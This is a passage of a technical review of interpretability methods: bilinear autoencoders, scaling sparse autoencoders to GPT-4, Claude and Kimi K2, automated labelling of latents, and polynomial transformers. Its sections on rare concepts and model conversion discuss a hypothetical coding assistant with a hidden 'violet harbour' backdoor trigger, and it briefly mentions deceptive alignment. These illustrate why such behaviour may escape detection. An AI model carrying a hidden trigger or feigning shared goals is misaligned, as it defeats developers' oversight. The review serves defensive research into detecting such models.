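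### Atomic, composite and quadratic latents

Dooms and colleagues build the latents from a shared pool of 16,384 products. A matrix C holds the weight of every product in every latent, so that

Wₐ = Σⱼ Cₐⱼ lⱼrⱼᵀ

The comparison covers three priors, which are assumptions about the form of the latents. In the atomic prior, each latent is a single product. In the composite prior, only 0.1% of C's entries may be non-zero, or about 16 products per latent on average, and training determines which latents get more. The quadratic prior leaves C unrestricted.

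Their idealised atomic latent has l = r = w, so its activity is (w·x)², which is high on both sides of the origin along w and low in the slab between. The sum of two such latents, (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)², is constant along an ellipse. Their difference, (w₁·x)² − (w₂·x)², is constant along a hyperbola and high where w₁ is present and w₂ is absent. Combining standard latents this way gains nothing, because the sum of two linear functions is also linear. In their implementation, l and r can differ even for atomic latents. Such a latent can have one positive and one negative eigenvalue, like the AND in the story model, but never two of the same sign, so it cannot be constant around a circle.

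A composite can. Let v₁ and v₂ be perpendicular directions of length one that span the plane of the circle, and let

W = (v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ)/√2

A point at angle θ on the circle is x = cos θ v₁ + sin θ v₂, and the latent's activity there is (cos²θ + sin²θ)/√2 ≈ 0.71 for every θ. This one latent therefore responds equally to every day of the week, or every month of the year. The latent's matrix has rank two, meaning two non-zero eigenvalues, and the latent is zero for any activation perpendicular to the plane.

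Such a composite does not achieve compact capture in the sense of Bhalla and colleagues, although Dooms and colleagues say it does. Capture requires rebuilding each point, and an activity that is the same everywhere carries no information about where on the circle x lies. Here the reconstruction zW is the same matrix for every θ, and the error formula above gives 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 0.5, so half the squared size of X is missing. Rebuilding X exactly takes two more latents, for cos 2θ and sin 2θ.

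The single composite does provide the plane, which its two eigenvectors span. Researchers can project activations onto these eigenvectors and see the circle. In a standard dictionary, we can read the day from the active latents, but no latent shows that the days form a circle.

### The missing sign and the selectivity theorem

Reconstructing X also loses the sign of x, because (−x)(−x)ᵀ = xxᵀ. If the months were evenly spaced on a circle centred on zero, January and July would be exact opposites and have the same X. This loses little information about the activation as a whole, since X determines x up to one overall sign. For example, (3, 1) and (−3, −1) give the same matrix, but (3, −1) gives a different one, with −3 instead of 3 off the diagonal.

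Single latents lose more information, because (w·x)² is the same for x and −x. Dooms and colleagues present this as an advantage when a model uses both ends of a direction for one concept, because a standard autoencoder then needs two latents. But opposite ends can also have opposite meanings. A squared projection would treat *not-good* and *not-bad* in Pearce and colleagues' story model almost identically. A bilinear autoencoder's latents can have negative activities, but these come from negative eigenvalues and don't restore the distinction. Appending a constant 1 to x would restore it, because X would then include the entries of x itself. Dooms and Gauderis mention bias terms only as a possible extension.

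A second claim, that atomic latents are far more selective than standard ones, rests on a theorem that uses different cutoffs on w·x for the two. For random activations x of length one, Dooms and colleagues compare how often an atomic latent, (w·x)², and a standard latent, w·x, exceed the same threshold τ. They give a ratio of about 10⁻⁵⁶ for τ = 0.5 and d = 1,024 dimensions. But (w·x)² exceeds 0.5 only if w·x is above 0.71 or below −0.71, while the standard latent is active whenever w·x is above 0.5. Their proof confirms that this mismatch causes the gap. The two probabilities shrink like e^(−τd/2) and e^(−τ²d/2), and the exponents differ only because the cutoff on w·x is √τ for the atomic latent and τ for the standard one. With the same cutoff on w·x, the atomic latent would be active exactly twice as often, because it is active for both positive and negative values beyond the cutoff.

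The figure of 10⁻⁵⁶ is also wrong; the exact distribution gives a ratio of about 10⁻⁹⁰. A typical projection in 1,024 dimensions is about 1/32, so the two cutoffs are 16 and 23 standard deviations from the mean. The proof's bell-curve approximation no longer holds that far out.

The Hoyer density allows a fairer comparison because it ignores scale. For normally distributed projections over many tokens, it is about 0.58 after squaring and 0.56 after a ReLU. Squaring alone therefore makes a latent no more selective than a ReLU does, so any extra selectivity has to come from training.

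### Results on Qwen 3.5

Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders with all three priors on the even-numbered layers of Qwen 3.5 0.8B. Across these layers, reconstruction error was lowest with the quadratic prior, higher with the composite prior and highest with the atomic prior. Results for Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B were consistent with this. Dooms and colleagues take this order as evidence that composites recover structure that atomic latents miss, but one would expect much the same order anyway, because each looser prior allows everything that the stricter one does.

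Their baseline is a top-k autoencoder with 32 active latents. It rebuilds x and not X, so they had to convert its error. If x and its reconstruction x̂ both have length one and the squared error between them is s, the error in the product matrix is

‖xxᵀ − x̂x̂ᵀ‖² = 2s − s²/2

An error of 0.2 thus becomes 0.38. Dooms and colleagues used the exact formula, which also covers reconstructions of other lengths, and found that the bilinear autoencoders beat the baseline in most layers and variants.

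The conversion is correct, but I put little weight on the bilinear autoencoders' win. Training minimised the error in X for the bilinear autoencoders and the error in x for the baseline. The baseline also describes each token with 32 numbers, while the bilinear autoencoder uses all 8,192 of its activities, eight times as many as x contains. The comparison doesn't limit small activities, which can add up.

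At layer 18, five dimensions described most composite latents well. Many were close to one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated ones. Without the limit on C, latents consistently had high rank, so the low-dimensional structure appears only when the prior requires it. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the assumptions in each sparse autoencoder design shape which concepts it can detect, and this applies equally to bilinear autoencoders.

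For a public viewer, Dooms and colleagues trained a composite autoencoder on layer 18 for longer, using about 64 million tokens. One of its latents responds to specific years, and another to references to the USA, with small clusters for the separate tokens of "U.S.". A third places uses of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol, and a fourth has opposite signs for "in" before a time and "in" before a place. These examples are hand-picked. A less selective sample, taken in index order, excluded dense latents, which made up about 10% of all latents. Some latents in that sample were mainly linear and others showed clusters. In the 2025 paper, Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates and saw some nonlinear structure in roughly half.

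Most of these examples are clusters or lines, and few are curves. The weekday results show that a picture of points in three dimensions can suggest a continuum that the model doesn't use. Neither paper checks whether a standard sparse autoencoder on the same layer has latents that together cover the same concepts, so the examples don't show that sparse autoencoders miss what bilinear autoencoders find.

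The dictionaries stay similar overall between training runs, but their individual latents can change. Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, and paired each latent with its best match in the other dictionary. Individual latents agreed by 15 to 50%, while the subspaces that the dictionaries span agreed by over 90% at similar sparsity. This is possible because different sets of latents can span nearly the same subspace. In the earlier paper, changing only the random seed left the overall similarity above 99%, though it fell considerably between the densest and the sparsest autoencoders. Standard sparse autoencoders also learn different latents from run to run, but the instability still matters because people inspect and name individual latents.

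None of this shows that Qwen uses what the latents describe. Dooms and colleagues leave causal ablation to future work, and it is harder than usual with this method. With a standard autoencoder, researchers can put x̂ back into the model and see how its behaviour changes. A bilinear autoencoder gives only X̂, which in general is not the product of any vector with itself, so there is no x̂ to put back. Researchers could remove the part of x that lies along a latent's eigenvectors, but that would also remove anything else the model stores in those directions. Dooms and colleagues hope that the known geometry will eventually make steering more precise by keeping the altered activation on the manifold. The largest model in either paper has about a billion parameters. Dooms and Gauderis list finding circuits, debugging failures and verifying safety properties in larger models as future applications.

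## What does it take to train a sparse autoencoder on a frontier-scale model?

Sparse autoencoders have been trained on much larger models than bilinear ones have. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained them on OpenAI's GPT-4. More recently, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described a run on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters.

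The steps are the same as for a small model. Researchers choose a layer, run text through the model, record the activations, train a dictionary on them and work out what its latents mean. But every step takes more resources, and some problems that hardly matter in a small dictionary, such as latents that never activate, become serious in a large one.

### Collecting the activations

A standard dictionary covers one place in the model, so researchers first have to decide where to record activations. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream at the middle layer. Gao and colleagues recorded five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, looking for a layer that holds many features but has not yet specialised in predicting the next token. Researchers can record at several layers in a single pass of the text through the model, but each extra layer adds more data.

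The open model Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers and activations of 5,120 entries, so each token's activations take about 10 kilobytes per layer at two bytes per entry. A billion tokens then take about 10 terabytes at one layer and 655 terabytes at all 64. A billion tokens may not be enough, since Gao and colleagues trained their largest GPT-4 sparse autoencoder on 40 billion.

### Training, and keeping latents alive

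The dictionary can be as large as a language model. Its encoder and decoder each have one parameter for each pair of a latent and an activation dimension. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width, but if it were 10,000, a dictionary with 16 million latents would have 320 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues had to split theirs into 512 parts.

They used the top-k form. The decoder can skip the inactive latents, but the encoder still has to score every latent to find the k highest. Code that exploits this sparsity cuts the arithmetic by up to a factor of six, and most of the remaining arithmetic is the scoring.

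Many latents in a large dictionary die during training, meaning they stop activating on any input. Researchers usually count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no countermeasures. They also report that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were alive. A month before the Sonnet results, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) had reported under 1% dead latents with its training recipe at the time and no trouble up to a few million latents, so a recipe that works at one size may not work at a larger one.

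Two changes prevented most of the dead latents in the autoencoders trained on GPT-4. The first was to start each latent with the same direction in the encoder as in the decoder. The second was an extra loss term that trains the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the error x − x̂ that remains after the active latents have produced the reconstruction x̂. This term pulls dead latents towards whatever the dictionary is missing and adds only about 10% to the computation. In the dictionary with 16 million latents, 7% were dead at the end of training.

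### How much a larger dictionary helps

Gao and colleagues trained GPT-4 dictionaries of many sizes and fitted a formula for the reconstruction error, as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. With n latents in total and k active at a time, the error is

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first part shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on n at all, so it is a floor that no number of latents can get below. Putting numbers into the formula gives these errors:

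| Latents | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit (the floor) | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The formula describes dictionaries trained until they stop improving. OpenAI lacked the compute to train a dictionary with 16 million latents that long, so the row for that size is an extrapolation.

Adding latents reduces error slowly. With 32 latents active, halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 71 times as many latents. Larger dictionaries also need more text, with the number of tokens required for convergence growing roughly as n to the power 0.65, where n is the number of latents. Anthropic notes that training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. Combined, these figures imply that halving that part of the error takes over 1,100 times the computation.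 The multiple could be higher, since Gao and colleagues point out that the token trend must break at some size, or each latent would eventually have almost no data to learn from.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a similar trend for autoencoders trained on vectors that summarise whole scientific abstracts. Error fell as n to a power between −0.12 and −0.18, and the fall was steeper when more latents were active. The GPT-4 formula gives exponents of −0.13 with 16 active latents and −0.19 with 64, although the comparison is loose because the embedding fit has no floor.

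All this is harder with larger language models. Within the GPT-4 family, bigger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents helped them less. Each latent also takes more compute when the activations are wider. The table therefore probably understates the difficulty for a model larger than GPT-4.

However, low reconstruction error alone does not make a dictionary useful. A dictionary with unlimited latents could assign a separate one to every possible activation, which would make the reconstruction perfect but explain nothing. Anthropic used the training loss to choose settings but warned that, at sufficient scale, a lower loss might no longer mean more useful latents.

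### What GPT-4 loses

Gao and colleagues measured how much the reconstruction leaves out by replacing GPT-4's activations with the output of the 16-million-latent dictionary. With this substitution, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The same dictionary recovers 98.2% of the model's performance by a more common measure, which compares the loss with the reconstruction to the loss with all activations set to zero. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly. Anthropic used a similar measure on a four-layer transformer, where dictionaries with 131,072 latents scored 84% with about 9 active latents and 96% with about 82.

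The 10% figure is much more informative, and it is sobering because GPT-4 probably has many abilities that safety researchers care about and that a model trained with a tenth of the compute lacks. The test also replaced activations at only one layer, and errors could add up if researchers replaced them at several layers at once. Gao and colleagues also report that when they looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones, many latents responded to a mixture of things, especially in GPT-4.

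### The open suites

OpenAI published a viewer for the GPT-4 latents, but outsiders can't run the dictionary on new text because they have no access to GPT-4's activations. Most independent research therefore uses open models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) observed that training costs were keeping researchers outside industry from using comprehensive sets of dictionaries. They released dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and for some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

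Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. It includes autoencoders trained at three places in every layer, as well as transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The dictionaries have up to about 256,000 latents at every layer and a million at four selected layers. They use JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero when it falls below its own learned threshold, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. According to Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total.

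The cross-layer transcoder takes the most resources to train because its latents read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. A 60-layer model therefore needs 1,830 decoder matrices instead of 60. McDougall and colleagues used sparse arithmetic to keep the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the parameter count still grows with the square of that number. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

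Alibaba's Qwen team released a comparable set in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). It covers the residual stream at every layer of seven models, the largest with 30 and 35 billion parameters. The dictionaries have 32,000 to 128,000 latents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists other open transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B and for Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

These suites cover far more layers than the GPT-4 and Claude work, but their dictionaries are far smaller and their models are well below frontier scale. Researchers also don't always use the largest dictionaries available. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which was meant to audit the tools that practitioners use, used dictionaries with 16,384 latents for its main experiments on Gemma 3 27B.

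### A trillion parameters overnight

Goodfire recorded activations for 3 billion tokens at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, about 33 terabytes after compression. Recording them at 100 tokens per second would have taken 347 days, so Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models to many users at high speed.

The model is so large that it is split across eight GPUs, and for much of the computation each GPU holds only part of the result. Goodfire copied the residual stream just after the MLP's contribution, where the GPUs have already combined their partial results. It first put the copy in spare GPU memory, and separate processes moved it to main memory and then to disk while the model processed the next batch. Since the server merges unrelated texts into one batch and cuts long texts into pieces, the software also had to track which text and position each activation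 came from.

Goodfire prepared the model's responses in advance and recorded activations as the model processed them. This was faster than recording during generation, because a language model generates text one token at a time but can process many tokens of a finished text in parallel. Each node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten nodes needed six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours.

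At the same speed, ten nodes would take a little over three days to collect activations for the 40 billion tokens used for GPT-4, and the data would fill about 440 terabytes. Collecting activations is therefore affordable for a well-funded company, even at this size. The quality of the resulting dictionary is unclear. Goodfire shows examples of latents and uses some of them to steer the model mid-reasoning, but it publishes no reconstruction scores and no equivalent of OpenAI's 10% figure. These results also come from the company's own account of its engineering.

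One layer is also not enough to find a circuit, since circuits usually run through many layers. Recording 60 layers instead of one would produce about 2 petabytes of data, and the system would have to write over 90 gigabytes per second instead of 1.5 to finish in the same six hours. Training each dictionary on activations as they arrive would avoid storing them, but it would still mean training 60 dictionaries.

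### Experts, long texts and model updates

Kimi K2 Thinking is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers replace the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A residual-stream autoencoder can be trained without accounting for this arrangement, because the experts' outputs are all added to the same vector. The resources needed to train it depend on the length of that vector, not the number of experts. For example, the activations of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, have 2,048 entries, the same as those of the ordinary Qwen3-1.7B.

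But a model with twenty times as many parameters may well pack more features into those 2,048 entries. *Qwen-Scope* includes dictionaries with 64 latents per entry for its mixture-of-experts models, compared with 16 for the ordinary ones, to capture finer distinctions. It doesn't establish how many latents such a model needs.

Gao and colleagues trained on passages of only 64 tokens and acknowledged that this might be too short to capture GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. A model working as an agent may act on an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, and 64-token passages produce no activations that depend on text that far back. Goodfire's software removes the engineering obstacle to training on long texts by reassembling them from their pieces, but for a fixed number of tokens, longer texts mean fewer distinct texts.

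Updating a model changes the activations that its dictionaries learned to describe. Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model by further training, so McDougall and colleagues further trained the base model's dictionaries too, using Gemma's own responses to real users' prompts. This converges faster than starting again, and earlier work at Google DeepMind suggests that most latents survive the change. By contrast, *Qwen-Scope* trained on the base model in six cases out of seven, so anyone studying the chat versions of those six has to check that the dictionaries still describe the chat models' activations well. A new base model trained from scratch needs new dictionaries and new labels.

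### Rare concepts

A trigger phrase like the coding assistant's "violet harbour" might occur less than once in 10 million tokens of ordinary text. A latent that responded only to this phrase would then count as dead, and the extra loss term would start training it to do something else. More text doesn't fix this unless the phrase also becomes more frequent. Researchers can add examples to the training text, but only for concepts they already suspect.

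The number of latents active at a time also matters. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe-SAIL*, trained dictionaries of 20,480 latents on MLP outputs in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using text about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. With 20 latents active, 366 were specific to these subjects. The count rose to 1,160 with 200 active, then fell to 775 with 500, 264 with 1,000 and zero with 2,000. Reconstruction error fell at every step, so choosing the dictionary with the lowest error would have meant choosing one with no safety latents.

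Weng and colleagues suggest that when many latents can be active, most cover frequent concepts, leaving few for rare ones. The result comes from a 3-billion-parameter model and training text already focused on the subjects in question. Ordinary web text would presumably give fewer latents for rare concepts.

### Labelling millions of latents

Nobody can label 16 million latents by hand, so researchers use language models to do it. An explainer model is given passages on which a latent is active and writes a short description of the latent. To check the description, a second model uses it to predict where the latent will be active in other passages. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the latent's actual activity.

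High scores can be misleading. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" still scored well, because the test gave too little weight to false alarms. Testing for false alarms properly took too much computation with GPT-4 as the predictor, so they used a method that needs much less but can only describe short patterns of tokens. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* raises a similar worry about the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is named for the passages that activate it most strongly, but most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge.

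Weng and colleagues had the predictor judge eight segments of each passage instead of every token, which cut the text it generated by about 55%. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the token-by-token scores. Their abstract describes this as a 55% cut in the cost of interpretation, but the reduction applies only to checking descriptions, not to writing them.

The descriptions were rather weak. DeepSeek-R1, the best of three explainer models, achieved an average correlation of 0.33, which corresponds to about 11% of the variance in a latent's activity. The smaller QwQ-32B achieved only 0.19.

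If writing and checking one label cost ten cents, labeling 16 million latents would cost $1.6 million for one layer and nearly $100 million for 60. It is more practical to label only the latents that matter for a given question. For GPT-2, Gao and colleagues estimated which latents most affected a chosen prediction and examined only those. Weng and colleagues rewrote thousands of passages to remove a sensitive concept, then kept the latents that were active on the originals but mostly inactive on the rewritten versions. This left 1,758 latents to describe across four subjects. The subjects did not include deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Pairs of passages are much harder to write for a concept like that.

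## Can weight-based analysis reach models of frontier size?

Researchers have trained a sparse autoencoder on a model with a trillion parameters, but they have applied the bilinear decomposition only to models with up to 335 million. The gap exists mainly because deployed models are not polynomials, so the exact decomposition doesn't apply to them. Even if a company trained a frontier-scale polynomial model, nobody could write down the polynomial for the whole network. Computing power explains little of the gap. To explain one output direction of one layer, researchers need the eigenvectors of a single matrix as wide as the model, and at a width of 8,192 a modern GPU finds them in minutes at most.

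### Where deployed models stop being polynomial

In the notation used earlier for a bilinear layer, a SwiGLU layer computes

D(swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx), with swish(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ)

Take one hidden unit and call its two inputs g = lₐ·x and v = rₐ·x. In a bilinear layer the unit's value is gv, and in SwiGLU it is swish(g)v. For g = 3, swish(g) is 2.86, so the two layers nearly agree. For g = −3 it is −0.14, which all but switches the unit off. An identity shows how far the unit is from a polynomial:

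swish(g)v = ½gv + ½gv tanh(g/2)

The part without the tanh is half a bilinear unit. The tanh part is negligible when g is close to zero, but it doubles the bilinear part when g is large and positive and cancels it when g is large and negative. Suppose g and v are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and g has variance 1. The best multiple of gv then explains about 70% of the variance in the unit's output. Adding a multiple of v raises this to 82%, and the fit gets worse with larger gate inputs. Deleting the Swish function from a trained model therefore changes the layer noticeably.

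Attention is further from a polynomial. Softmax turns a head's query-key scores, s = q·k, into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Bilinear attention instead gives each head two sets of queries and keys and multiplies the two scores:

weight = (q·k)(q′·k′)

Each score is a product of two linear functions of the activations, so the weight has degree four. Multiplying the weight by the value gives the head's output degree five.

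Softmax and bilinear attention weight positions differently. Suppose three positions have scores of 4, 1 and 0, and bilinear attention's two sets of queries and keys are identical. Softmax gives weights of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, while bilinear attention gives 16, 1 and 0. If the activations double, the scores rise to 16, 4 and 0. Softmax then puts more than 99.99% of the weight on one position, but the first two bilinear weights stay in the ratio 16 to 1. With two different sets of queries and keys, bilinear weights can also be negative.

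Attention scores, before softmax, are polynomials in the activations even in deployed models. If x and y are the activations at two positions, the score is xᵀWy, where the matrix W comes directly from the query and key weights. Because x and y differ, the antisymmetric part of W affects the score, unlike in a bilinear layer. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) studies such matrices in trained language models and summarises each by a few numbers that don't depend on the choice of axes. The summaries of trained matrices cluster near those of rank-one matrices, which involve just one direction for the query and one for the key, but a matrix can have a similar summary without being close to rank one. O'Desky also proves that the symmetric part of a typical query-key matrix has as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. This follows from how the matrix is built, so it is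 not evidence of what the head learned. Even when the scores are readable, the head still applies softmax to them before computing its output.

Normalisation is a smaller problem. The usual form, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Doubling the input to a bilinear layer quadruples its output, so rescaling the input doesn't change which directions interact. But it does change the size of the layer's output relative to the residual stream, and the divisor varies from token to token. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, claims that RMSNorm can be treated as part of a tensor network, a large tensor expressed through smaller ones, but doesn't give the argument there. He concedes that his models also normalise queries and keys, which doesn't fit this treatment. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* avoids the issue by rescaling everything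 just before the output, using a single number per text computed from the first token. The router in a mixture-of-experts model is not polynomial either, because its choice of experts jumps as the activation changes.

### The price of a polynomial transformer

If polynomial models performed as well as ordinary ones, developers could train them instead. Riggs trained four language models with about 500 million parameters each on FineWeb, covering every combination of SwiGLU or bilinear layers with softmax or bilinear attention. To reach a loss of 3.0, the fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data than the standard one. Nearly all of this increase came from the bilinear attention, since replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference.

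Riggs's own estimate is much wider, from 15% worse to 10% better. The models with bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters because they use a second set of queries and keys. For a fairer baseline, he tried differential attention, a published softmax variant, but it did so badly that he suspects poor settings or a bug. Softmax attention ran much faster because it used a specialised GPU routine. He did not write one for bilinear attention, and treated the two as equally fast per step.

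Bilinear attention could be faster than softmax attention on long texts. Softmax compares every pair of positions, so for n tokens and heads of width d its work grows as n²d. Without softmax, the multiplications can be reordered so that the work grows as nd³. That is less once n exceeds d², or about 16,000 tokens for heads of width 128 (Riggs's post gives 1,600, which doesn't match this scaling). But a bilinear head is more limited in the attention patterns it can produce, because its pattern, written as an n by n matrix, has rank at most d², whereas softmax can produce full rank. For heads of width 128, the limit is 16,384, even in a text of a million tokens.

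At the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear versions did much worse. Riggs thinks the more likely explanation is that other people had tuned his training code for softmax attention at that size, though the result could also mean that the bilinear versions catch up with scale.

Pearce and colleagues had earlier compared SwiGLU and bilinear versions of the MLP layers alone, in a six-layer story model with about 30 million parameters. The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer passes through the data. With equal training time, the losses were nearly identical, at 1.336 and 1.337. Riggs found almost no penalty for replacing only the MLP layers, so these small percentages evidently depend on the set-up.

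Both comparisons measure only the average loss in predicting the next token. Nobody seems to have published a comparison for a fully bilinear transformer above 500 million parameters, or tested such a model on finding one fact in a long document, where softmax's ability to single out a position should help most. Coding, multi-step reasoning and reinforcement learning are also untested. Riggs doubts that developers would deploy these models at the frontier if the penalty at scale were around 50%. His experiments cost about $500 in total, so we could learn much more for a modest sum.

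### Converting a model that already exists

Researchers can also start from a trained SwiGLU model and remove the Swish function gradually. A version with an adjustable constant β,

swish(g) = g/(1 + e^(−βg))

is the usual function at β = 1 and simply g/2 at β = 0, where the layer is bilinear. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters that its developers had trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens of further training and then trained for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a copy trained on the same text with β left alone, which corresponds to about 5% higher perplexity. This took one GPU and 0.013% as many tokens as the original training.

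In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues found that setting β to zero at once led to the same loss as lowering it gradually. They tuned the ordinary model on 105 million tokens. The bilinear version's loss was 0.16 higher after the same number of tokens, and 0.06 higher after 500 million, when it was still improving.

These results are encouraging, but the conversion covers only the MLP layers. Softmax attention and normalisation remain, so researchers could decompose each of TinyLlama's 22 MLP layers separately but could not combine them into one polynomial. Neither paper decomposes the converted model.

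The more serious problem for safety work is that conversion produces a different model. Pearce and colleagues warn that the extra training may change knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and they recommend using and studying the bilinear version. Suppose that developers convert the coding assistant with the "violet harbour" trigger. The phrase almost never appears in the conversion text, so nothing in that training would preserve the behaviour or reliably remove it. Finding no trigger in the converted copy would therefore tell us little about the original. So developers would have to deploy the converted model and accept any loss of performance.

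### A polynomial too large to write down

Even if a company trained a fully polynomial model, the model would have too many terms to interpret one by one, as Riggs acknowledges. Each bilinear layer doubles the polynomial's degree, so L layers give degree 2ᴸ. With three layers and 256 inputs, the degree is eight and each output has about 500 trillion coefficients. A transformer block with bilinear attention and a bilinear layer multiplies the degree by ten, so 60 blocks give degree 10⁶⁰.

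Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) showed in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* how to compute some properties of the polynomial without writing it out. Their χ-nets are stacks of bilinear layers, each with a constant 1 appended to its input. A χ-net with L layers unfolds into a tree in which each layer combines two copies of the layer below, down to 2ᴸ copies of the input. All copies of a layer share weights, so a computer has to store each layer only once.

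Gram-based recursion uses this repetition. Let entry (i, j) of a matrix G be the inner product of the coefficient tensors of outputs i and j, meaning the sum of the products of their matching entries. At the input, G is the identity matrix. Each bilinear layer then turns G into

G′ = ½ D[(LGLᵀ) ⊙ (RGRᵀ) + (LGRᵀ) ⊙ (RGLᵀ)]Dᵀ

This applies the kernel trick of the bilinear autoencoders once per layer. The formula has two products because swapping L and R doesn't change what a layer computes.

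For example, let the first layer compute y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₁x₂, and let the second compute z = y₁y₂. The coefficient matrix of y₁ has a single 1, so its squared size is 1. The matrix of y₂ has two entries of ½, so its squared size is ½. The two matrices do not overlap, so G after the first layer is diagonal, with entries 1 and ½. For the second layer the formula gives ½(1 × ½ + 0) = ¼. Direct calculation agrees. Multiplying out gives z = x₁³x₂, whose tensor has 16 entries. Four of them are ¼ and the rest are zero, so their squares sum to ¼. The recursion gets this answer without constructing the tensor, and it would be just as easy if the tensor had 10¹⁸ entries.

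The recursion also scales well to wide models. At a width of 8,192, with four times as many hidden units, each layer takes roughly 10¹⁴ operations, which a modern GPU can do in a few seconds. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* extends the recursion to bilinear attention and uses it to measure how similar two networks are. But its only language model has two attention layers, no MLP layers and 2.9 million parameters, of which fewer than 800,000 are in the attention layers.

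### Finding the directions that matter

Because a similarity score doesn't show what a network computes, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues designed ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation), an algorithm to find the directions in each layer that matter most to the whole network.

ODT first works up from the input, rewriting each layer so that the coefficient tensors of its outputs are orthonormal. It moves whatever is left over into the next layer, so the network still computes the same function. ODT then works down from the output and computes a matrix for each layer that measures how strongly each direction contributes to the final polynomial. The eigenvectors of this matrix become the new directions, and the eigenvalues rank them by contribution. Finally, ODT removes the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

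Dooms and colleagues tried ODT on a three-layer network of width 256 that classifies photographs of house-number digits. They removed about 70% of the dimensions without losing any of the network's 85% accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. Decomposing each layer separately doesn't reveal this structure. At each of the four places between layers, that approach found between 83 and 229 effective dimensions, while ODT found between 2 and 13, by a measure that gives little weight to minor directions. An analysis that treats layers separately can't detect when a direction that looks important within one layer isn't used by later layers.

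The network was also much simpler than its degree suggests. About 90% of the size of the first two layers' tensors came from interactions with the constant 1, so those layers were close to linear and most of the real multiplication happened in the last one. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels and get recognisable digits. For the same reason, the experiment hardly tested whether people can understand a polynomial that really has degree eight. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret if they contain complicated interactions across layers.

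In an appendix, χ-nets are reported to be 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth, although the abstract describes them as equal to their baselines in accuracy. Dooms and colleagues also found that extra passes through the data helped ReLU networks but sometimes did not help χ-nets, so longer training may not close the gap when data is scarce.

ODT takes time proportional to L times h⁴, where L is the number of layers and h is the width. Going from width 256 to 8,192 multiplies the work per layer by 32⁴, or about a million. The work at width 256 is so small that a million times as much would still take somewhere between a minute and an hour per layer on a modern GPU. Memory is the tighter limit, as Dooms and colleagues point out, because ODT writes out each layer's full tensor of h³ entries. At four bytes per entry, that is 67 megabytes for width 256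 and 2.2 terabytes for width 8,192, which a company with a large cluster could manage.

I see depth as the bigger obstacle. ODT guarantees that the whole tensor changes by at most a fraction ε if the share removed at each layer stays below

ε²/(2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1)

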